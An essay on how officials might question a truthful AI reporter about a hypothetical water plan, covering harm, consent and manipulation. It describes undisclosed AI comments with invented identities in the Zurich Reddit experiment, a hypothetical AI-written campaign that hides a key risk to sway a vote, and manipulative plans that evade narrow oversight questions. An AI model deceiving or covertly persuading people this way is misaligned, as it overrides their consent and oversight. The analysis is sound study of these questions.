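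Newer models can also judge the same rule differently depending on whether they see it alone or with other rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 conversations and 57 rules based on OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. The models answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether a reply broke a rule. Depending on the model, the verdicts on 65 to 79 per cent of the rules changed significantly when it saw all 57 together instead of one at a time. The models were almost always more lenient when they saw the rules together. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it judged that rule alone,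 but found no violation when it judged the whole set.

Liao and colleagues called a model inconsistent if its verdict on the whole set of rules differed from the verdict its separate answers implied. This happened in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations with two rules, and in 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. Occasional slips would explain some of that increase. A judge that wrongly reports a violation one time in 100 will raise at least one false alarm across 57 separate questions 44 per cent of the time. But random slips do not explain why the verdicts on so many individual rules shifted in the same direction. Officials with a long list of vague rules might therefore get a stricter verdict on the water plan by asking about each rule separately than by asking whether the plan breaks any of them.

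Models also appear to have learned much of what people mean by breaking a rule. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that models' verdicts, like people's, depend on both a rule's wording and its purpose. Changing the instructions or the labels on the answer scale shifted the verdicts but did not remove this pattern.

All these judges can make plain mistakes that a truthful reporter would not, but even without mistakes there would be no correct answer about the guide dog, because the people who use the rule disagree about it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that a model that puts a definite label on such a case hides the disagreement and takes the decision away from people who are accountable for it. They mention a school district in Iowa that had to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts" and in 2023 used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue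 instead of reviewing each book by hand. If the reporter answers "no" to "Is the water contaminated?", it settles what the region's law means without a hearing or an appeal.

### Whether a good future needs these answers

Christiano and colleagues defend narrow elicitation because doubt about whether people are alive and healthy is already a warning, and harder questions can be left to people's later selves. Their procedure for deferring those questions only requires people to look one day ahead. A person compares possible versions of herself tomorrow, asks the reporter what has happened to each, and chooses which one to trust with the next decision. If one version has missed a meal, she will probably prefer another. The version she picks chooses a successor in the same way, and the AI finally acts on what it predicts the last person in the chain would want, so nobody has to judge the distant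 future in today's words. Christiano and colleagues concede that small errors may build up along the chain, but people without AI run the same risk, because their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow.

This works well for the strawberry, because nobody's safety depends on what to call it and the owner can leave it on the plate. It works less well when something new affects people directly without hurting them. Some people with Parkinson's disease have an implant that steadies their hands by sending electrical pulses into the brain. If someone asks whether these people move normally because their brains are working in the ordinary way, the truthful answer is "no", as it would be for people whose neurons were under hostile control.

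A false alarm does little harm if the AI can easily offer another plan, as in the SmartVault. But false alarms may be hard to avoid in a long plan. Suppose each of the water plan's 100 steps has an independent 3 per cent chance of introducing something that existing words do not clearly cover. Only about 5 per cent of such plans would be free of ambiguity, so officials who treated every ambiguity as a warning would refuse about 19 plans out of 20, including many that would do no damage.

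Christiano and colleagues could fairly reply that they mean only ambiguity about whether people are safe, which a plastic roof over a marsh would not create. But then their argument doesn't help the officials with the marsh, or with most of their other questions.

Whether people are healthy can become ambiguous even while everyone feels well. Suppose the bacteria from the mains settle in people's intestines and permanently replace the ones already there. Nobody falls ill, and some people digest their food better. Doctors might disagree about whether a body that depends on manufactured bacteria is healthy. The officials could leave that question to their later selves, but by then everyone would have the bacteria. Delegation works only if waiting keeps the choice open, so the officials would need to ask which steps people could still reverse in year ten. By then, people may also be so used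 to the bacteria that they call the condition healthy, and the ambiguity would have disappeared without anyone making a decision.

### Chance and clever plans

Christiano and colleagues also admit that narrow questions cannot distinguish "noise in the environment" from a clever plan that works in ways people do not understand. The reporter may call Bob's "7" random whether nothing in particular caused it or a machine chose it as part of a scheme. It is debatable whether "random" is true in the second case, but Christiano and colleagues accept the answer because the owner has no better concept for what happened. Narrow questions would still reveal that the people on camera are dead and the picture is a fake, but not that living people have come under some subtle influence.

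One example is a 10-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has designed to make a viewer devote himself to paperclips. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful. If he looks back over his thinking, he sees nothing wrong with it, so asking him whether things went well will not reveal the manipulation.

Christiano and colleagues propose comparing him with the people he might have become. Before watching, he had no strong preference between this advertisement and many others. Suppose there were 1,000 in all, and 999 would have left him thinking that a world full of paperclips is a bad outcome. His enthusiasm is then a rare result among futures that looked equally good to him beforehand, so the AI should give it little weight, even if nobody knows how the advertisement worked.

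The comparison can also go wrong. Suppose people think clearly only in air of a certain composition, and in most other air they lose their judgement too gradually for an observer to notice. Clear thinking is then rare across the possible atmospheres, so the comparison would count against it. To avoid this, the AI would have to recognise which kinds of change might disturb human judgement, even if it couldn't say how.

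The officials could try the same comparison on the water plan. The plan changes the chemicals at the treatment works, and the reporter predicts that people will be content with their water in year ten. If the officials suspect the chemicals, they can ask directly whether anything in the water will affect people's mood. That question is clear. If they have no words for the influence, they can ask, "Would people be this content under most of the plans we would have rated equally good?" A "no" would show that the contentment is unusual, but not whether the plan manipulates people or simply gives them better water. The predictor would also have to forecast the results of plans nobody will carry out, and Christiano and colleagues are unsure how far an AI could answer such questions.

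## Will the plan harm anyone?

Most officials would want to know early on whether the water plan will harm anyone, and they can ask this question without understanding any of the 100 steps. But a truthful answer depends largely on things the question leaves open, such as what the officials are comparing the plan with.

### Ten deaths among 10 million people

Suppose the plan gives each of the region's 10 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying because of it, whether from a new chemical at the treatment works or in a collision with a construction lorry. On average, it will kill ten people. If the deaths are independent, the chance that nobody dies is 0.999999 to the power of 10 million, or about 0.005 per cent, so the reporter will answer "yes".

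Good and bad plans would get the same answer. If nobody replaces the old mains, contaminated water might kill 400 people over the same ten years. The answer would be "yes" for a plan that prevents all 400 deaths and causes ten, and also for one that prevents none and causes 4,000. "No" would become the more likely answer only if each person's risk fell below about one in 14 million. If injuries and higher bills also count as harm, a "yes" is even more certain. The officials would learn almost nothing from it because they could have predicted it.

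A "no" can be misleading too. Suppose instead that the plan carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a failure at the treatment works that would kill 10,000 people, scattered at random across the region. Each person's risk is again one in a million, and the average number of deaths is again ten. But the chance that nobody dies is now 99.9 per cent, so an honest reporter, which gives the most probable answer, will say "no".

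If exposing people to a risk itself harms them, the answer is "yes" for both versions, because both expose all 10 million people. Philosophers disagree about whether it does. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* examines the idea and contrasts it with McCarthy's view that someone who imposes a risk may have to compensate people it never harmed.

People also react very differently to equal risks. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argued that most people consider one premature death worse than any number of moderate headaches. They consider it worse still to expose 5 million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death from poisonous gas, which would kill five of them on average. But few people object if 5 million headache sufferers each drive out to buy medicine, even if the drive carries the same risk. These judgements seem circular, with death worse than headaches, the risk worse than death,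 and headaches worse than the risk.

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern argue that there is no real circle, because people treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas. If so, people in the region might accept ten deaths from lorries but refuse a plan that caused ten deaths from a chemical. The officials could not foresee this from the number of deaths alone.

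### Worse off than what?

Most philosophers who define harm do so by comparison. The best-known definition is the counterfactual comparative account, which Hanna (2015) states in *Harm*. Under this account, an event harms someone overall if they would be better off in the closest possible world in which it does not happen. The word "overall" allows for mixed effects. A rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of a river has injured her, but she is better off overall than if he had left her there.

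The farmer who loses a fiftieth of her water uses 100 units a year today and will have 98 in year ten under the plan, not counting her compensation. Without the plan, the falling water table would leave her with 90. A rival plan would leave her with 99, and the law entitles her to 95.

| Compared with | Her water | Does the plan leave her worse off? |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | Yes |
| Year ten without any plan | 90 | No |
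| Year ten under the rival plan | 99 | Yes |
| Her legal entitlement | 95 | No |

Each comparison has a clear answer. The difficulty is that the reporter could have all five figures and still be unable to tell which comparison the officials meant.

The counterfactual account compares the farmer's situation under the plan with what it would have been if the officials had rejected the plan, rather than with her situation today or her entitlement. To answer a question about her water, the reporter must therefore predict what the officials would have done instead. If they would have done nothing, the plan does not harm her, but if they would have adopted the rival plan, it does.

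### Cannonballs, golf clubs and people not yet born

Even when the comparison is settled, the counterfactual account gives strange results in some cases. Ben Bradley, who considered it the most plausible account available, argued in 2012 that two kinds of case are enough to refute it.

One problem is pre-emption, in which one cause of a bad outcome acts just before another would have. In Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which seems wrong. The water plan could raise the same problem if its new wells drained a village's pond in March and a mine would otherwise have drained it in April. On this account, the villagers would lose only a month of water because of the plan.

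For some purposes, that is the right result. Officials deciding whether to approve the plan need to know that rejecting it would not save the pond. But if the villagers demand compensation, the mining company can say it never touched the pond, and the officials can say the pond would have been lost anyway, so the villagers would be owed nothing for a loss that someone clearly caused.

The other kind of case is a failure to benefit. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs, so on the counterfactual account the decision harms him. If the water plan brings piped water to 19 villages and the planners decide to leave out a twentieth, that decision also harms the twentieth village on this account. Most people would probably say the planners had merely failed to help it, unless they had promised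 to connect it.

The account also has trouble with people who owe their existence to the plan. Over ten years, the plan will move families and change people's jobs, which affects which couples meet and when they have children. A generation later, many of the region's residents would never have been born without the plan. Suppose the main aquifer runs dry in year 25 and a 12-year-old girl falls ill from the shortage. If her parents met only because the plan moved them to the same town, she would not have been healthier without it, because she would not have existed. As long as her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the plan has made her worse off. On this account, a plan could ruin a whole generation's water supply and harm very few of its members. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem and associate it with Derek Parfit.

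Elizabeth Harman avoids the problem by dropping the comparison. On her account, one person harms another by causing pain, disease, disability or death, whatever would have happened otherwise, so the girl's illness counts. But some harms do not leave anyone in a bad state. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a thief who steals half of someone's lottery winnings. The victim is still rich, but the thief has surely harmed him.

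### Whether to give up the word

Bradley called the concept of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and thought philosophers should replace it with less problematic ones. If the officials took his advice, they would ask how long people will live, how much water they will have and who will lose a home, but not whether any of this amounts to harm.

Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) defended the counterfactual account against five objections, including pre-emption, failure to benefit and the non-identity problem. Hanna later defended it against both of Bradley's objections. De Villiers-Botha replied, in another paper called *Harm*, that Hanna's defence fails and that Bradley's two problems have the same root cause.

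In *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme argues that the counterfactual account goes wrong because it judges every act by the same criterion. He thinks a situation raises a particular question about what is good for someone, and only some of the alternatives are relevant to that question. This fits the drained pond well, because officials choosing between plans and a court awarding compensation face different questions about the same wells. They may therefore need to compare what happens to the wells with different alternatives.

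A practical objection to Bradley is that laws already use the word "harm". In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) found more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Union's draft AI Act. Officials bound by such a law can't stop asking about harm, but they can ask about plainer facts first.

### One disease and two ways of counting

Computer scientists have tried to make the concept precise enough for a machine to apply. Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual account into a formula. Someone first chooses a default action for comparison, such as giving a patient no treatment, and a number U, called utility, that measures how well off the patient is. The harm done by an action is then

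harm = max(0, U(default) − U(actual)).

If the result is uncertain, the formula is averaged over the possible cases. Harm is never negative, so a gain to one patient does not cancel a loss to another.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A drastic treatment cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both have a survival rate of 80 per cent, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors consistently prefer the mild one. Their formula gives a reason for this preference. The mild treatment harms nobody, because every patient who dies on it would have died anyway. The drastic treatment harms 10 per cent of patients, because half of the 20 per cent it kills would have recovered without it.

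Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The test for what caused an outcome is to change the action in the model while keeping some other facts as they actually were. In Batman's case, this means removing the heart attack but keeping the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. He then survives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. The same test shows that the plan harmed the villagers by draining their pond. Batman does not harm Robin by not giving him golf clubs, because Robin has no reason to expect a set and going without leaves him at the default utility. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the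 default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues applied this definition to the same two treatments, with a cured patient as the default. The table shows how many of 1,000 patients each choice harms. The figure of 460 for no treatment follows from the same reasoning but is not in their paper. All the counts assume that a patient's responses to the disease and to each treatment are independent.

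| Choice | Deaths | Harmed, with no treatment as the default action | Harmed, with a cure as the default utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 500 | 0 | 460 |
| Mild treatment | 200 | 0 | 160 |
| Drastic treatment | 200 | 100 | 200 |

200 patients die on the mild treatment. The drastic treatment would have cured 160 of them, so on this definition choosing the mild one harms those 160. Nothing would have saved the other 40. The drastic treatment harms all 200 patients who die on it, because it kills them, even though the disease would have killed 100 of them anyway.

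Nobody disputes the facts about these patients. But when asked "Does the mild treatment harm anyone?", a reporter could truthfully answer "no" under one definition of harm and "yes" under the other.

Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default action is to give no treatment, a hospital that turns everyone away harms nobody, and so does less harm than one that gives the drastic treatment and saves 300 more lives. Richens and colleagues reply that doctors normally measure a medicine's harm against no treatment or a placebo, and that they call a medicine less effective, not harmful, if it works less well than another. Richens and colleagues also recommend weighing harm against utility rather than minimising harm alone. Their rule subtracts a multiple of the harm from the average utility, and the user chooses the multiple.

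Richens and colleagues also argue that the rival definition counts some harmless choices as harmful. In their example, an officer can swim out to rescue a drowning soldier or stay on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer stays, and a second will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue. The officer stays, and the first sharpshooter kills the soldier. Because the second sharpshooter did not fire, the definition allows us to imagine a rescue in which he still does not fire. The soldier survives in that case, so the officer counts as having harmed him by staying, even though the soldier would have died either way.

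In another of their cases, a thief takes some of Bob's money, and a colleague who feels sorry for Bob gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with what he had before. If that is the default utility, he has not fallen below it, so the theft did not harm him. Richens and colleagues can count the theft as harm by considering only its direct effect on Bob's money and ignoring the gift. In the same way, the farmer's payment might mean that the plan did not harm her, or that it harmed her and someone compensated her.

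Neither definition specifies the default. Richens and colleagues consider "Was this action harmful?" ambiguous until someone says what to compare the action with. Beckers and colleagues see room for disagreement about the default as a strength of their approach, because it makes the source of a dispute explicit. The choice of default can reverse a decision. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery restores full health, with a utility of 1, but has a 10 per cent chance of killing her. If the default is full health, the medication causes a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an average harm of 0.1. If she has grown used to her condition and the default is 0.5, the medication causes no harm and the surgery an average harm of 0.05. The officials would face a similar reversal if people had lived with poor water for so long that they no longer expected anything better.

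### What nobody can observe

Both definitions depend on what would have happened to the same person under a different choice. A trial that gave the drastic treatment to half of its patients and nothing to the others would find survival rates of 80 and 50 per cent. These rates don't show how many patients the treatment harmed compared with no treatment. The share is zero if everyone it killed would have died anyway, and 20 per cent if they would all have recovered without it. The figure of 10 per cent assumes independence.

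Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call it "dangerously misguided" to base treatment decisions on outcomes that nobody can observe. They defend the usual rule of treating patients if this raises the average survival rate. Under that rule, doctors should choose the drastic treatment over doing nothing, since it raises survival by 30 percentage points. Dawid and Senn are criticising work by Judea Pearl and others. Scott Mueller and Pearl want doctors to consider separately how many patients a treatment saves and how many it harms, and to give more weight to the harm. With independent responses, the drastic treatment saves 40 per cent of patients and harms 10 per cent, so a doctor who gave each harmed patient more than four times the weight of each saved patient would not use it.

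Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, compare this kind of harm with one that experiments can measure directly, and show that the choice between them has practical consequences. In their 2024 *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, they argue that supporters and opponents of counterfactuals will make equivalent decisions in "uncontroversial settings". *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends the counterfactual approach as coherent and lets decision-makers choose whether to use it. This answers the charge that the approach is confused, but a coherent rule can still rely on numbers that nobody can check.

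Richens and colleagues applied the approach to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model based on trials of the drug to compare different doses with no dose. A lower dose reduced the estimated harm by 90 per cent and the estimated benefit by only 2 per cent, compared with the dose that relieved symptoms most on average. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses.

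The officials may be better placed than these researchers. A predictor that tracks the physical world in enough detail could forecast the same person's life with and without the plan, and a truthful reporter could pass on the result. But over ten years and 10 million people, some of these forecasts will be little better than guesses, and a plain "yes" or "no" will not show which ones.

### Better questions about deaths

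The officials could avoid the word "harm" and ask about deaths. Three versions of the water plan, each causing ten deaths on average, show what different questions reveal. In the first, the deaths come from scattered accidents. In the second, they come from the rare failure at the treatment works. In the third, a new disinfectant is certain to kill ten people who use dialysis machines at home, and nobody else.

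| Question | Scattered accidents | Rare failure | Dialysis patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will anyone die because of the plan? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Will more than 100 people die because of it? | No | No | No |
| Is the chance of more than 100 deaths above one in 10,000? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the plan give anyone a risk of death above one in 10,000? | No | No | Yes |

The threshold "more than 100 deaths" improves on "anyone", which is almost certain to get a "yes" for every large plan. A "yes" would now be alarming, but all three versions get a "no", as would a plan that killed 99 people or one that killed nobody. Other thresholds help less than one might expect. Seven well-chosen thresholds would lead the officials to a figure of ten for the scattered accidents, but to zero for the rare failure, because its most probable outcome by far is that nobody dies.

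The last two questions in the table separate all three versions with two bits, because one is about the chance of a disaster and the other is about the most exposed person. Someone has to think of both questions, but they apply to almost any plan, so the officials could put them on a standard list. If the fourth answer is "yes", the officials can ask who is at risk, and they might save the dialysis patients with ten water filters.

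These questions still count only the deaths that the plan causes. A plan that kills 150 people and prevents 400 other deaths fails the 100-death test. Leaving the old mains in place passes, even though those 400 people die, because no plan caused their deaths. To avoid this, the officials could compare the plan with the best alternative.

"Would any other available plan lead to fewer deaths in total?" is a good question because the answer is hard to guess and a "yes" gives the people asking a reason to look further. The answer doesn't show whether the best plan is good enough, and it covers only the plans the AI has considered. Beckers and colleagues show how much the list of options matters with the example of Bob, who is injured when his self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. If the car's only other option was to do nothing, which would have hurt Bob much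 worse, the manufacturer can argue that the swerve was justified. If the car could also have alerted Bob, and he would then have avoided both the stationary car and the fence, he has a much stronger complaint.

The comparison stops being useful if the officials apply it to individuals. Among 10 million people, any pipeline route will suit some better than others. The answer to "Would anyone be better off under another plan?" will therefore almost always be "yes", and the answer to "Is there another plan that would make someone better off and nobody worse off?" will almost always be "no".

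At their most thorough, the officials could ask for the full distribution of effects. Even just labelling each person as better off, worse off or unaffected could take almost 16 million bits. A summary of ten numbers, such as how many people will lose more than a tenth of their income, is more practical. It takes about 95 bits if each number has two significant figures. That is close to the length at which Christiano would begin to worry about the safety of a message, but the summary gives the officials a reasonable picture of the plan.

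But a summary doesn't show who is affected. Beckers and colleagues note that people would feel very differently about a policy that harmed 1,000 people chosen at random and one that harmed 1,000 poor people from a single minority. They suggest penalizing a policy if it does much more harm to some group than to the average person, but someone must list the groups in advance. Officials would probably list the poor and the elderly, but might not think of people with dialysis machines.

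The summary can also leave out how many people the plan kills who would otherwise have lived. The mild and drastic treatments have the same distribution of outcomes, with 800 survivors and 200 deaths among 1,000 patients. To see the difference, the officials need to compare each patient's outcome with what would have happened to that patient otherwise. They can ask for this comparison in two short questions: "How many people will live because of the plan who would otherwise have died?" and "How many will die because of it who would otherwise have lived?" For the drastic treatment, compared with no treatment, the answers are 400 and 100. These answers leave out the 100 patients whom the treatment kills just before the disease would have, and whose families may well think the doctors harmed them.

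## Did the people affected consent?

If a patient agrees to a dangerous operation and it goes badly despite the surgeon's care, most people think the surgeon has not wronged her. The officials might likewise accept the water plan, which will leave some people worse off, if those people have agreed to it. They could ask the reporter, "Did the people affected consent?" Two experiments on social media users show that someone who knows all the relevant facts could still defend either a yes or a no.

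### A week of edited news feeds

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed which posts 689,003 of its users saw. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested whether emotions can spread without direct contact between people. Facebook's News Feed already showed users only a selection of their friends' posts. During the experiment, software also hid some posts containing a positive word from one group and some containing a negative word from another. Each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance, depending on the user, of being hidden on any one viewing of the feed. Users could still find it on the friend's page. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

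Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote roughly one fewer positive word per 1,000, and their use of negative words rose slightly. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions had spread between people "without their awareness".

Facebook did not ask these users beforehand. Kramer and colleagues wrote that everyone accepts the Data Use Policy when opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". They reasoned that the experiment complied with the policy because only software had read the posts. That addresses privacy but doesn't show that users had agreed to let Facebook alter their feeds to test the effect on their emotions. The journalist Kashmir Hill reported in 2014 that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment.

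Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that the project fell outside its ethics rules because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal that published the paper normally expects researchers to follow US federal policy on human subjects, under which people should usually give informed consent and be able to opt out. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow that policy. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (July 2014), Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, defended the decision to publish but called it a "matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected those principles. The journal did not retract the paper. Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study the wrong way.

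One could answer "yes" because users had accepted a service that always filtered their friends' posts and constantly tested new ways of doing so. But users expected Facebook to look for posts that would interest them and had no reason to expect an experiment on their mood, so one could also answer "no".

### Arguments from invented people

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted about 1,700 comments written by language models there to test how well AI can persuade. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers started with 34 accounts, but Reddit hid the posts of 21 within two weeks.

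The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators described the experiment in a post that appears in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). The invented commenters included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A separate model guessed each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so the comments could appeal to that person.

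Members did not know about this until the moderators told them in April 2025, a month after the researchers told the moderators. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. They also considered the forum an ethical setting because its members ask for arguments against their own views.

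A university ethics committee reviewed the project in 2024. It warned that the Reddit study would be "exceptionally" challenging, and gave the researchers non-binding advice to tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The moderators say the researchers later switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee.

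After the moderators complained, the university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The university also described the risks as "minimal" and thought the findings too important to suppress. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers defended the study, then apologised and decided not to publish it. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left before the study began.

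"No" is easier to defend here than in Facebook's case, because the forum's written rules banned undisclosed AI and the researchers broke them. The moderators also said they would have refused permission. The argument for "yes" is that members had asked strangers to change their minds, which the researchers tried to do, but members had asked under those rules.

### Five conditions in one word

Ethicists usually divide consent into several conditions. A common list has five:

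- **Capacity:** the person is able to make the decision.
- **Information:** someone has told them what matters.
- **Understanding:** they have grasped it.
- **Voluntariness:** nobody has forced or improperly pressured them.
- **Scope:** what happens is what they agreed to.

Each condition for consent is a matter of degree. Capacity grows during childhood and can fade in old age. People may be given one sentence of information or 1,000 pages, and they may understand less from the longer version. A villager who must choose between a new house and no compensation has a freer choice than someone facing a gun, but her choice is still constrained. If she agrees to wells in her valley, it may be unclear whether she has also agreed to drilling at night.

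| Condition | Facebook | Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Facebook admits users from age 13, and the paper mentions no age check | The researchers had only a model's guesses at people's ages |
| Information | A general policy on the use of data | Nothing about the study |
| Understanding | Users probably did not expect an experiment on emotions | Members probably thought they were arguing with people |
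| Voluntariness | Users could leave Facebook but could not refuse the experiment alone | Members could ignore a comment but could not refuse the experiment |
| Scope | Users had accepted a filtered feed | Members had invited arguments, under rules against hidden AI |

Even if the officials treat each of the five conditions as either met or unmet, there are 32 possible patterns, and consent is complete only when all five are met. A "yes" to "Did she consent?" identifies that pattern, but a "no" leaves the other 31, which include anything from an undelivered leaflet to a threat. Asking about each condition separately would show which pattern it is.

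A single yes/no answer about consent also has to cover many people. If each of the region's 10 million people has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of the five conditions, independently of the others, only 59 per cent will meet all five. About 4.1 million would fall short on at least one, so the answer to "Did everyone consent?" would be "no", as it would be for a plan imposed by force.

### How much people must be told

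British courts have a standard for how much information a person needs in order to consent. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her this, because the obstetrician knew the risk of serious injury to the baby was much smaller and thought most women who heard about it would choose a caesarean. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was left with severe disabilities.

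In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled for the patient and held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court refused to reduce materiality to a percentage.

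Montgomery had sued for negligence. British courts generally accept that a patient has consented if she understood in broad terms what the doctor was going to do, even if the doctor should have told her more. In such a case, a truthful "yes" to "Did she consent?" would not reveal the doctor's failure. The officials would have to ask separately whether anyone left out a material risk.

The standard applies to doctors, but it also helps in judging the two experiments. The forum's rule is good evidence that its members attached significance to whether a person or an AI was writing. Facebook's users had no such rule, and the effect on them was tiny. But many people would want to know that a company was testing their emotions, however small the effect, so a reasonable user might have thought the test significant.

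### Lies about small things

Philosophers disagree about whether a lie about a minor matter voids consent. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), Tom Dougherty argued that someone who lies to get sex has not obtained valid consent if the other person would have refused knowing the truth, however trivial the matter seems to others. People are entitled to decide for their own reasons who may touch them, so even a lie about hair color could void consent.

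On the more lenient view, only deception about important facts, such as who the other person is or what they are going to do, voids consent. A smaller lie may be wrong, but it doesn't void consent. Otherwise, a man who exaggerates his love of dogs on a date could be guilty of something close to assault. Dougherty's view respects each person's priorities but can attach very serious consequences to small lies. The lenient view avoids this, but it requires someone else to decide which facts are important for the person deceived.

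People also disagree about whether it matters much that an AI wrote an argument. One commenter on Retraction Watch's article thought only the words mattered, since everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* argues that authorship does matter, because readers can ask what a human writer wants and decide whether to trust them, but do not know why a program produces a particular argument.

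The invented identities in the Zurich study are harder to dismiss as minor. When a commenter supports a claim with his own experience of rape, that experience is part of the evidence, so inventing the identity also means inventing evidence. A comment that made only an abstract argument would be closer to borderline.

### A vote on the water plan

Suppose six million residents vote on the water plan, and 53 per cent support it. The AI that designed the plan also wrote the campaign leaflets, although officials signed them. Every statement in the leaflets was true, but each household received the arguments most likely to persuade it, and none was told that the main aquifer might run dry in year 25. If the campaign had presented both sides equally well, only 47 per cent would have voted for the plan.

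The officials ask the reporter the questions below, which are worded so that "yes" is always reassuring.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Were the voters adults who could understand the ballot paper? | Yes |
| Did they vote in secret, without threats or payments? | Yes |
| Was every statement in the campaign true? | Yes |
| Does the plan match its description on the ballot paper? | Yes |
| Did voters know that the campaign was trying to persuade them? | Yes |
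| Did the campaign mention every risk that most voters would have thought important? | No |
| Did voters know that the AI behind the plan wrote the campaign? | No |
| Would the plan have won if the campaign had presented both sides equally well? | No |
| Did most of the people whom the plan will move vote for it? | No |

Officials who asked only the first five questions would find nothing wrong. The sixth question applies to the campaign the Supreme Court's idea of a material risk. The reporter can answer it for most voters, although a doctor must also consider what matters to the particular patient. The officials should also follow the court in asking whether the campaign mentioned reasonable alternatives, such as the rival plan that would leave the farmer more water.

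On the seventh question, the officials can ask how many supporters would have voted against the plan if they had known who wrote the leaflets, without settling the dispute about minor lies. If more than 180,000 would have, the deception changed the result. If 500 would have, Dougherty's argument may still apply to them, but the plan would have won anyway.

A majority can outvote the people with most to lose. If 12,000 of the voters live in villages that the reservoirs will flood, they make up only 0.2 per cent of those who voted. Even if they all voted against the plan, the total would barely change, and the region could approve the plan although none of the villagers had consented to move.

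Experiments suggest that a campaign could plausibly shift the vote this far. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which people had a short conversation with a partisan chatbot. About one in ten people in Canada and Poland then changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. A month later, about half of the effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States, the only two countries for which the article gives follow-up results. However, the experiments measured voting intentions rather than votes, and the participants knew they were talking to an AI.

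Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared hidden with open persuasion among 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points.

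Kalla concludes that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people into such conversations. But residents facing a vote on their water supply have a good reason to ask a chatbot about it. If half of the 53 per cent who would otherwise oppose the plan asked one, and 21 per cent of those who asked changed sides, support would rise from 47 to almost 53 per cent. So the officials should not be reassured to learn that the persuasion was open.

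### Approval in year ten

The officials could instead ask whether people will approve of the plan once they have lived with it. Some researchers who study misinformation tell volunteers at the start that they are taking part in research, but reveal its exact purpose only afterwards. The Zurich researchers did not tell forum members at the start that they were part of a study, and many members were angry when they found out. But the moderators' announcement had only about 1,500 comments two days later, in a forum of 3.8 million members, and the commenters may not have been typical.

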